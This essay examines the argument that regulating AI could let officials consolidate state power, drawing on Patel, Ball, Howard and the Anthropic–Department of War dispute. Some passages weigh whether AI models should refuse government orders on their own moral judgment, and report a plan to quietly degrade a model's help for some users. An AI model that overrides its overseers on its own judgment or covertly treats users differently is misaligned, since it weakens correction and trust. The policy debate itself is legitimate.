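# Government Regulation of AI and the Concentration of State Power

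## What the argument claims

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by using legal powers to decide how companies may build, release or sell AI systems. Many opponents of such rules think that others exaggerate the dangers of AI, or that the rules cost too much. Other opponents, most of whom take the dangers seriously, argue that a government strong enough to control AI would also have an unusually good tool for consolidating power. Its officeholders could use the powers of the state to weaken their rivals and the institutions that check them, until they became hard to remove or restrain. A regulator of parks or road traffic has no comparable tool, even if its officials behave badly.

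A regulator is a public body that applies the law in one field. Its staff write detailed rules, inspect companies and punish breaches. Some regulators also run a licensing system, under which an activity is illegal until the government permits it. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this for aircraft. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI regulation follow the agency's example.

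Legislators cannot foresee every case, so they usually pass a statute that sets out aims and general duties, and delegate the rest to a regulator or a minister. California's legislators tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI systems. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill would have required developers to assess the risks of their systems and created an office called the Frontier Model Division to oversee that work. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, a 2024 post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out that the office could also have changed at will the amount of computing power at which a modified version of a covered model fell under the law. That is wide discretion, meaning the freedom officials have to decide whether, when and against whom to use a legal power. Most regulators belong to the executive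 branch, the part of government that carries out the law, which includes the president or prime minister, ministries, agencies, police and armed forces.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because it is general-purpose, the same model can write software, tutor a child or search police records.

### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. People use AI in almost every activity, so control over AI reaches almost as far.
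2. Laws on uncertain dangers use broad terms, and officials can turn those terms to other ends.
3. Whoever controls AI models also controls what the models tell people.
4. AI systems can replace the soldiers, police officers and clerks whose cooperation rulers now need.
5. An executive branch that works through AI can act faster than its overseers can respond, and the result may be hard to undo.

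Broad terms are hard to avoid in AI laws. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but could not tell what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A legislator in that position can write a narrow law that may miss the danger, or a broad one that leaves officials to define the danger later.

The third premise follows from the fact that language models mostly produce text. An official who can block a model or punish its developer has some influence over what its users read. In October 2026, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so puts constitutionally protected expression at risk.

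Premises 4 and 5 concern the government's own use of AI. An automated executive is an executive branch in which AI systems do much of the work that civil servants, police and soldiers do now. Amodei, who wants the government to have power to block dangerous models, accepts both premises. He warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to object to, and that a seizure of power could happen very quickly or in secret. Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to change beyond recognition in that time.

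### Who has made the argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a narrow, supervised service. The people who keep full access, mostly inside a few companies, gain an advantage over everyone else. Those who want power will then seek jobs in the companies, or in the government departments that decide who gets access. He wrote that a licensing board with the final say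 would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard considered two futures. If AI levels off, licensing is at worst unnecessary and gives some companies an unfair advantage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the case the white paper addresses, licensing does the most damage, and the damage may be impossible to reverse. His objection therefore grows stronger as AI becomes more powerful, unlike most objections to regulation. He also thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent. That view has held up poorly, since by June 2026 Amodei could report that AI models write most of the code at the major AI companies.

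Howard worried mainly about companies. Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an April 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, focused on governments. Tabarrok argued that officials answer to voters inside their own borders and within their own terms of office, so they have little reason to care about a worldwide or distant catastrophe and strong reasons to want military AI. He also expected them to want AI for "predictive policing, propaganda, and other forms of population control" and thought that rules on private developers would not affect those projects.

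David Mathers replied on the forum that governments can spend heavily on military AI whether or not they restrain private companies, so the worry gives no reason to leave companies alone. This is a real gap in the argument, because a government can automate its own police without a regulator. Premises 4 and 5 therefore count against regulation only if something connects them to power over companies.

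The same post drew a sharper exchange on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated AI risk. Commenting on Tabarrok, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that the controls wanted by the people most worried about AI have a significant chance of causing a totalitarian catastrophe, or of leaving AI with governments that are worse than companies at making it do what people intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, thought some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. He wanted companies to report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under totalitarian rule, supported a pause in AI development partly to gain time to avoid totalitarianism.

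Ball came to his fear by considering a more ordinary case, California's AI bill SB 1047. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, which the blog Marginal Revolution published in 2024, he objected that the bill would make developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no "hazardous capability". His Hyperdimensional post described how established professions and an agency eager to prove its worth could gradually stretch a narrow safety law, without anyone wanting to be a dictator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and Ball discussed the veto on a Lawfare podcast. California's later law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Its requirements include safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, according to *What is California's AI safety law?* from the think tank Brookings.

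Dwarkesh Patel gave the fullest version of the argument in March 2026, in his essay *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now*. He also read it aloud on his interview podcast, the Dwarkesh Podcast, as *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). The US Department of War had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Patel thought the department had every right to stop buying from Anthropic, and said he would probably have done the same. He objected to its threat to destroy a company for refusing to sell on the government's terms.

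Patel starts from the forecast that within twenty years AI systems will make up 99 per cent of the workforce in the armed forces, the civil government and the private sector. He also expects citizens to depend on AI for commerce, information and advice on how to vote, and he calls it the "substrate" of future civilisation. On that view, a government that controlled AI could do far worse things than mass surveillance. The larger question is whether the systems should obey the company that made them, the user, the law or their own moral sense. Patel thinks it very dangerous for a government to dictate the answer.

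Patel then considers how a hostile official could use the terms a regulator would have to apply. Anthropic had written that nuclear or financial regulation might be the right comparison for the most advanced systems. Advocates of such regulation speak of catastrophic risk, threats to national security and "autonomy risk", the danger that an AI system acts outside human control. Patel imagines an official calling a model deceptive for telling users that the government's tariff policy is misguided, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. If a model refuses a government order because it judges the order wrong, the official could call that autonomy risk.

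This last case supplies the link that Mathers found missing. Patel recalls that in 1989 East German border guards refused to fire on citizens crossing to the West, and that the regime collapsed. An automated executive would face no such refusal unless its AI systems could also refuse orders. A regulator with authority over autonomy risk could forbid developers to build systems that refuse, which would give the government the obedient workforce described in premise 4.

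Another of Patel's forecasts on the Dwarkesh Podcast weakens the link, however. He expects freely available models to match the frontier about a year later. A government could then run its surveillance on a free model even if every leading company refused to help, so denying officials a regulator would not stop them from getting obedient systems.

Patel concedes to his opponents that safety measures are costly and that a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals, so he accepts that coordination could reduce some of the risk. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect the government to leave AI entirely alone. But he says he does not know how to "design a regulatory apparatus" that would not tempt a government to take control of the future. He adds that he went back and forth on the question while working on the essay.

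Patel provisionally proposes banning particular destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, as free societies did with the products of industrialisation, and passing laws on how the government itself may use AI. A ban on cyberattacks does little about the problem he has just conceded, since it gives rival developers no reason to slow down together. Officials would also have to interpret the laws on the government's own conduct, and Patel points out that the National Security Agency used the 2001 Patriot Act, under a secret court order, to justify collecting Americans' phone records. His position also depends on a prediction that many companies will stay competitive. He agrees that if a single developer gained an insurmountable lead, it would be unacceptable for that developer to be a private company.

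### Caution about design, or no regulator

Even if all five premises are true, they do not show that a country is better off without an AI regulator, because they describe only the danger of having one. Someone who wants that conclusion must also show that unregulated AI is less dangerous and that no legal design would make the regulator much safer.

Tabarrok points to the American environmental campaigners of the 1970s, who won strict laws on the review of construction projects. He says those laws now delay solar and wind farms while oil and gas projects get exemptions. A forum member writing as tlevin replies that this shows only what governments do by default. To argue against regulating AI at all, tlevin says, Tabarrok would have to explain why the failures are a better guide than successes such as the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol. Tabarrok accepts that he is making a claim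 about defaults, but insists that advocates who spread fear of AI also lend support to bad laws they never asked for.

Most of the others urge only caution about how regulation is designed. Howard favours rules on high-risk applications and duties of disclosure. Ball later co-wrote a proposal for regulation, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), under which statutes would cover large AI developers as organisations instead of particular models or their uses. At Cato, Jennifer Huddleston, in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, asks Congress to clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers so that they cannot use export controls, procurement or informal pressure to pick winners. In July 2026 Londoño went further, suggesting in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the administration's handling of frontier models might be worse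 than an "FDA for AI", a licensing agency modelled on the US drug regulator. The comparison is striking from a libertarian, and it makes sense only if officials can have more freedom without a formal regulator than with one.

Amodei would limit the power to block a model to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and add protections against political favouritism. He and Patel disagree mainly about whether such limits would restrain a president determined to get around them.

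### Claims that resemble it

This argument concerns a consolidation of power, in which officials control companies in order to stay in office. People often confuse it with a complaint about regulatory capture, in which companies control their regulators and use them to serve their own interests. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes capture as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) uses a wider definition that includes institutions with political power, but the purpose of capture is still unjust enrichment.

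Evidence of one abuse is therefore weak evidence of the other. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin examined 100 articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fit patterns of corporate capture. Those cases reveal little about whether presidents or ministers would turn a regulator on their critics. The remedies also differ, because rules that keep lobbyists away from a regulator don't protect it from a president who can dismiss its head. The two abuses can still occur together, as when a licensing board protects the companies that please the government and refuses the rest. Ball's story falls between the two, because the groups that influence the regulator are professions that fear competition from AI.

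A company might also seize power for itself, using AI that nobody else has. Howard warned that the groups with full access to the best models could become more powerful than any state. People who fear this often want a stronger government that can inspect and stop the company, so fear of corporate power and fear of state power can lead a legislature to support opposing laws.

The worry about state power is separate from the most familiar complaint about regulation, that it slows innovation. Even if a regulator approved every model within a day, at no cost to the developer, its officials could still ask for a favour first. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that people often treat the whole debate over AI governance as a trade-off between security and innovation. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial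 Intelligence* (2026), argues that government control also harms speech and freedom, but calls the harm to competition and innovation the most obvious danger. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* objects that licensing reduces the number of companies and pushes them towards standard products.

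## How control over AI compares with other kinds of regulation

The argument's first premise, that control over AI reaches into almost every activity, proves little by itself, because electricity reaches at least as far and few people fear the officials who regulate it. How badly an official can abuse a regulatory power depends on five features of the thing under regulation:

- how many activities depend on it (its reach);
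- whether people who lose it have a substitute;
- how few firms officials must press in order to control it;
- whether it carries speech;
- whether the state itself becomes more capable by controlling it.

Six cases compare roughly as follows:

| | Reach | Substitutes | Firms to press | Carries speech | Gain to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large events in a city park | Narrow | Other venues | None | Sometimes | None |
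| Discharges into a river | Narrow | Treatment, other sites | Many, scattered | No | None |
| Road traffic | Wide | Few | None | No | Little |
| Broadcast television | Narrow | Few in 1972, many now | A few owners | Yes | Little |
| Nuclear material in 1946 | Narrow | None | None, since the state owned it | Scientific information only | Very large |
| Frontier AI models | Wide | Older or weaker models | A few developers and hosts | Yes | Very large |

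Only frontier AI combines a wide reach with few firms, speech and a large gain to the state.

### Parks, rivers and roads

A city can use its control of parks to restrict speech, because protesters need somewhere to gather. Chicago's park authority required a permit for any event of more than fifty people, and campaigners for legal marijuana sued after it refused some of their applications. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, Scalia (2002), writing for a unanimous US Supreme Court, upheld the system because it gave officials little discretion. They could refuse a permit only on 13 listed grounds, such as an earlier booking or unpaid damage, and none of the grounds concerned what a speaker might say. They had to decide within 28 days and give written reasons for a refusal, and an applicant could appeal to the superintendent and then to a state court. Scalia contrasted this with the English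 Printing Act of 1662, under which an official could suppress any book he found seditious or offensive.

The campaigners objected that officials "may" refuse on the listed grounds but need not, so they could overlook a friend's missing paperwork and enforce the rules on an enemy. The Court replied that judges could deal with favouritism if a pattern appeared. Waiting for a pattern is reasonable when a group loses one afternoon in a park with each mistake, but it would be a poor safeguard if each mistake kept a company's main product off the market.

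A river discharge permit gives officials even less power over people. Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory that releases pollutants through a pipe into a river needs a permit, and officials set the limits on what it may release. A vindictive official could ruin the factory's owner, but would gain no power over people who do not depend on that factory.

Roads are closer to AI in how many people they affect, and officials have used their control over roads against a rival. In September 2013, allies of Chris Christie, then governor of New Jersey, closed lanes leading from the town of Fort Lee to the George Washington Bridge because the town's mayor had declined to back Christie's re-election. The traffic jams lasted four days and affected everyone in Fort Lee, including Christie's own voters, and the reason for the closures eventually became public.

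An AI company can treat each user differently, and users may never notice. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a June 2026 post on his newsletter Stratechery, the business analyst Ben Thompson described how Anthropic had planned to quietly make its model Fable 5 less helpful to people developing frontier models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It announced the plan publicly and later decided not to hide the reduced help from users. An official with power over a developer could still ask it to use the same technique on other subjects or users.

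### Broadcast licences

A US television station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission, which judges whether the station serves "the public interest". Newspapers don't need a licence. Frank Stanton, a former president of CBS, recalled in an oral history for Columbia University that the Nixon White House could not retaliate against the printed press, so it targeted the Washington Post through its owner's television stations.

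A recording from 15 September 1972, three months after the Watergate burglary, supports the general point. President Richard Nixon told two aides that the Washington Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" out of the affair, because it had a television station and was "going to have to get it renewed". In the Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting*, his lawyer John Dean then remarks that outsiders were applying more often for licences held by other companies, and Nixon answers that such applicants would be very active in this case. According to the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log*, he had dictated a memo a month earlier on subjects including the Post's publisher Katharine Graham, television licences and plans for after the election.

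Around the new year, rival groups applied for the licences of the Post company's stations in Miami and Jacksonville. The trade magazine Broadcasting reported in *Post-Newsweek first victim in 1973 challenge season* (1973) that Nixon supporters were prominent among them. The stations' lawyer, D’Alemberte, recalled in *A Rememberance of Courage* (2002) that Florida had about 30 television stations and only the Post company's were challenged. The company's share price fell from $38 to $16 or $17 within months, although the wider market also fell that year. The FCC, whose chairman had once led the Republican Party, renewed both licences. The tape contains no order to recruit the challengers. Stanton said that John Mitchell, Nixon's former attorney general, had recruited them, but he linked this to a quarrel over a documentary about the Pentagon, so his memory is weak evidence.

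The administration also offered rewards. Nixon's telecommunications adviser, Clay Whitehead, proposed to lengthen broadcasting licences from three years to five and make renewal easier. He paired the offer with a demand that local stations take control of the network news they carried. Broadcasting (1973) called this package the "Whitehead doctrine". Ray, who had run the FCC's complaints division for 17 years, found in *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (1990) that politics influenced the commission's decisions under both parties.

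The disputes returned in 2025, after President Donald Trump made Brendan Carr chairman of the FCC. In July the commission approved the sale of Paramount, the owner of CBS, about three weeks after Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview. In September Carr suggested that ABC's stations could face consequences for a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended Kimmel's show for almost a week.

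In April 2026, the day after Trump called for Kimmel's firing, the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply early to renew their licences (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026). The licences had between two and five years left to run (CBS News, *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*, 2026), and the commission had not used its power of early review for more than half a century (Reason, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*, 2026). Carr said the reason was possible racial discrimination in the diversity programmes of Disney, which owns ABC. Reason reports that he also made clear the review would cover the public interest, a standard that in his view rules out programming biased against the president.

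Disney sued in August. *Disney Is Fighting FCC 'At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court'* (Hearn, 2026) reported Carr's reply that Disney was suing too early because the commission had not yet decided anything about the licences. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan rejected that defence and temporarily blocked the review. She reasoned that losing its licences would threaten a broadcaster's existence, so an early review was enough to frighten a broadcaster "of ordinary firmness". The FCC says she is wrong on the facts and the law.

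ABC's lawyers told the court that the pressure had already changed the network's programming, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026). Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, went to YouTube instead of television, and the talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates in the months before the November elections. The ruling came three weeks after those elections.

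The FCC got these results without revoking any licences. It needed only a review, a vague standard and a company with a lot to lose, and an AI licensing agency could easily have all three. AliKhan relied heavily on public statements by Trump and Carr, and an official who made the same threats by telephone would leave a court much less evidence. An AI regulator might be in a stronger position than the FCC in one respect, because Talarico's audience could still find him on YouTube.

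### Atomic energy

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made a new civilian government agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissionable material in the United States and of almost every plant that could make it. Companies took part mainly as its contractors. Information about making weapons or atomic power was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the country could face the death penalty. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence.

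Officials also used nuclear secrecy against critics. In 1954 the commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime weapons laboratory and later advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The US energy secretary annulled that decision in 2022, citing a flawed process. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb worked, although its author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

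Even so, the monopoly never gave a president much power over ordinary citizens, because almost nobody outside the nuclear programme needed plutonium. The state gained enormous military power but could hardly use it against a newspaper or an opposition party. AI is different because a model that can help plan a military operation can also read private messages and answer voters' questions.

### Nuclear weapons or industrialisation

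Some writers conclude from the nuclear comparison that no state would leave advanced AI in private hands. In his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. As quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he asked readers to imagine the country developing atomic bombs by "letting Uber just improvise".

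In *Anthropic and Alignment*, a March 2026 Stratechery post, Thompson considered what would follow from taking literally Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nuclear weapons limit what other states dare to do, which is why the United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea. A company that built something equally powerful, and insisted on deciding how the armed forces used it, would be building a rival to the US military. Thompson concluded that unless the company accepted a subordinate position, the government would destroy it or remove its chief executive.

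Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, called this the most influential version of the claim that Anthropic was foolish to resist. The economist Noah Smith drew on it in his Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, where he described a struggle between the corporation and the nation-state over who has ultimate power.

Thompson told the talk show TBPN that he was predicting what governments would do, not endorsing it. He also noted two weaknesses in the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can track and intercept fissile material, but a trained model is software. And the US government started the nuclear programme itself, whereas AI developers spend so much that they can survive only by selling to everyone, which makes the government one small customer among many.

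Patel prefers to compare AI with industrialisation because, he says, AI has thousands of uses in every sector, unlike a nuclear bomb, which does one thing. If Thompson's reasoning had applied to the Industrial Revolution, the state could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused its terms. Free societies instead banned or regulated particular weapons, even though industry had made aerial bombing and chemical warfare possible. Patel adds that the government did not need to coerce Anthropic, because it could have turned to half a dozen of the company's competitors.

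The policy analyst James Pethokoukis told the newsletter From the New World that if the whole economy uses AI, a department that manages AI is like a department that manages the economy. His comparison applies to a regulator of every use of AI. A regulator of only frontier models would deal with a handful of developers, which would make its job practical but also make those developers easy to pressure.

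Thompson and Aschenbrenner are right that a government that expects AI to decide wars will not treat AI developers as ordinary suppliers, whether or not it has set up a regulator. But predicting what powerful officials will tolerate does not show that people would be safer with those officials in charge.

Patel is right about reach, but he oversimplifies the history. In 1942 the US government stopped manufacturers from building cars for civilians so that the factories could make weapons. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. Free societies have sometimes taken control of industry and had to give it back after a court ruling or the end of a war. Patel's preferred remedy also works best when the damage is limited and the police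 can catch the offender, which may not be true of an attack with a biological weapon.

If both comparisons are partly right, the fear of an AI regulator is more justified. Control of plutonium gave the state military power but little influence over daily life. The state affected daily life when it controlled factories, but that didn't let officials see what citizens read or thought. Control of AI could give a government military power, economic power and influence over what people learn, all through the same few companies.

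### The state as regulator and user

The executive branch wants to use the AI models it would regulate, whereas a road authority gains nothing from the cars it inspects. During the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, a licensing agency in the same executive branch could have made approval of Anthropic's next model conditional on the company giving in.

Patel's estimate of the cost of AI surveillance shows how much a state might gain. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. If a freely available model processed one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at a hundredth of a cent per frame, the annual bill would be about $30 billion. Patel expects prices to fall tenfold each year, which would reduce the bill to $300 million after two years. His estimate covers only the processing, and a government would also have to obtain the images.

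Congress has dealt with a conflict of this kind before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety until 1974, when Congress broke up the commission and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A separation like that offers less protection if the president can direct both bodies.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some of the state's own use of AI. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private contractor. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, whose agencies remain subject to national law and human-rights law. If an intelligence agency's system is later used for ordinary police work, the Act applies to that use. It also restricts police use of live face recognition in public places and bans some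 kinds of social scoring, including by public authorities.

Some rules that bind everyone except the state widen its advantage, while others hardly affect it. If developers must test their models and report accidents, the public and the intelligence services can still use the same models, and the gap between them hardly changes. If a regulator keeps a model from the public while the intelligence services keep using it, the gap grows with every refusal, much as Howard feared in 2023. Legislators also don't have to exempt the state entirely. The US Clean Water Act, for example, binds federal facilities, and a president who wants to exempt one must renew the exemption each year and report it to Congress.

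### Existing powers and open models

Many governments that control money, electricity and telecommunications are still democracies, which is good evidence that broad control alone does not lead to tyranny. The reason may be that officials have little discretion. In most democracies an electricity company must serve any customer who pays, and its regulator has no say over how customers use the electricity. Many central banks set interest rates independently of ministers. Where officials have more discretion, they have sometimes used it against opponents. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers, without a court order, to make banks freeze the accounts of people linked to the truckers' protests. A federal judge later ruled its use of those powers unreasonable.

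Nixon's 1972 meeting shows how an official can obstruct the misuse of a power. In the second part of the transcript at the Nixon Presidential Library, he and his aides discussed turning the tax authority on Democrats after the election. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, suggested also pulling the files of some Republicans and not looking at them. Dean suggested expanding a general compliance programme, which would catch many Democrats without appearing to single them out. The head of the tax authority, Johnnie Walters, had not given them what they wanted, and Nixon said that Walters would be out the day after the election. The episode supports trust in existing institutions. It also shows that the safety of a broad power can depend on the people who carry it out, and an automated executive would employ fewer of them.

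Patel's own account suggests that a new AI regulator would add less to the government's power than he fears. He says a president can already obstruct permits for the power plants that data centres need, bring antitrust cases, or quietly require other technology companies to cut off an AI developer as a condition of their federal contracts. A licensing agency would still give the government new power, because its officials could act on AI models directly and every developer would need their approval.

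Competition and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken any point of control. Thompson says that open models, mainly from China, already copy the leading American ones and turn them into commodities. A regulator that punished one company for its model's opinions would then mostly drive users to another model.

But even a free model has to run somewhere, and the largest ones need data centres. Thompson notes that Anthropic relies on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for hosting and that all three have contracts with the Department of War, so officials might put pressure on the hosts without approaching the developer.

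The law can also remove the substitutes. If every powerful model needed a licence, an unlicensed open model would be illegal, and officials could present a ban on Chinese models as a security measure. How many substitutes remain depends largely on which models the law covers. A licensing rule that covers only the newest models lets people keep using last year's, while a rule with a fixed threshold of computing power will cover more of the models in ordinary use each year as computing gets cheaper.

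## Broad legal terms and their use against a disfavoured company

Legislators tend to use broad terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "national security" in AI laws because a list of forbidden capabilities soon goes out of date and developers can work around it. A claim of catastrophic risk is a prediction, so an official who exaggerates the risk is hard to prove wrong. A claim about national security often depends on secret evidence, and judges usually defer to the executive branch on such claims.

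An official who enforces such a law has discretion over at least five decisions:

- **Definition:** which facts count as the danger that the law names.
- **Target:** which company to pursue, if several fit the definition.
- **Evidence:** how much proof to require before acting.
- **Remedy:** whether to send a warning, impose a fine or ban the product.
- **Timing:** whether to act at once or hear the company first.

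Someone who wants to punish a critic cares most about being able to choose the target. If a law defines a violation so broadly that every company in an industry commits it, an official can pick the one that has annoyed the president and truthfully report that it broke the law.

### A refusal as an "autonomy risk"

Patel's example of the disobedient model shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Suppose a regulator may block any model that poses an "autonomy risk", which it defines as a tendency to act against the instructions of the people in charge. The definition has a sound purpose, since a powerful model that ignores instructions could do great harm. A police agency then asks a model to compile files on people who attended opposition rallies, and the model refuses.

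The refusal fits the definition, and the agency's logs are genuine evidence of it. Every commercial model refuses some requests, so the regulator can choose which developer to pursue. It can block the model, even just before an election, until the developer retrains it to comply. Other developers would probably notice and train their own models to obey. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel lists some of the refusals officials could eliminate this way: refusals to help with mass surveillance, prosecute political enemies, or carry out unconstitutional military orders.

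A legislature could prevent this use of the term "autonomy risk" by defining it as taking actions that nobody authorised, such as breaking into another computer, and stating that openly declining a task does not count. That would protect the model in the example, but the distinction is harder to defend in wartime, when a model that stops work halfway through an operation could get soldiers killed. An official who lost the argument over "autonomy risk" could also invoke "national security" instead.

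### How rules on models could drift

In 2024 Dean Ball objected to rules that regulate AI models rather than people's conduct. A conduct rule forbids an act, such as breaking into a computer, whatever tool the person uses. A model rule places duties on the developer regardless of how people later use the model.

His Hyperdimensional post makes two assumptions. Within 10 to 20 years, AI will threaten the interests of groups with political influence, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. Regulators will also feel pressure from those groups and from the politicians who listen to them. Ball then imagines a regulator like the Frontier Model Division in California's SB 1047, and uses state schools as his example:

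1. Legislators create an agency to guard against catastrophes. It cannot approve or reject models. Its staff receive safety certificates from developers and file them.
2. No catastrophe comes. If a terrorist did use AI to disable a water plant, the FBI would take over anyway. The staff have little to do and want to prove their worth.
3. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs. State schools lose pupils and dismiss employees, and the teachers' unions treat this as an emergency.
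4. The AI tutors run on the same general-purpose models that the agency oversees. Legislators ask its staff whether the models are biased and whether they follow the state curriculum. The staff have no legal authority over these questions, but they are the state's experts on the models, and the legislature controls their budget.
5. The staff reread the certificates. Developers have given "reasonable" assurances of safety, and experts disagree about good practice, so the staff can always find something to doubt. They write a stern letter or demand internal records, and perhaps the state sues.
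6. Legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers. It also lowers the computing threshold for modified models, perhaps industry by industry, until the law covers almost any AI product used in education.

This scenario is easier to believe than Patel's because everyone in it responds to ordinary incentives, but it would happen only if every step went the same way. A judge who heard the lawsuit might well question whether school enrolment has anything to do with catastrophic risk. People would also lose useful services, and established professions would be protected from competition. That would be harmful, but it would not make a president or governor harder to remove.

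A reader who commented on the post shared Ball's fears but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that if a scandal breaks and no agency exists, politicians will panic and pass a broader law, subject to the same bad incentives. A minimal law passed early might prevent that.

### Anthropic's contract and the ultimatum

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) is a real case against which to test these fears, although it involved no AI regulator. Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

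US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the department were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets on its own.

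In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

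Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from some government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Congress passed that act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government make companies prioritise defence orders.

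The Argument's headline *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* describes the tension between the two threats. They do not strictly contradict each other, since a military can need a product and still distrust its maker. But Hegseth offered them as alternative punishments for the same refusal, which suggests that he chose them as leverage in a negotiation.

The blogger Scott Alexander thought using the Defense Production Act would have been less bad than a designation. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, he argued that using the Act would make the government look authoritarian and lead Congress to question the law, and that officials should face those consequences for forcing unwilling scientists to help with surveillance. A designation, he argued, would let them do the same damage while claiming to protect the country from a threat.

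Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

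Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed at once. The housing finance regulator and the Treasury dropped Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours.

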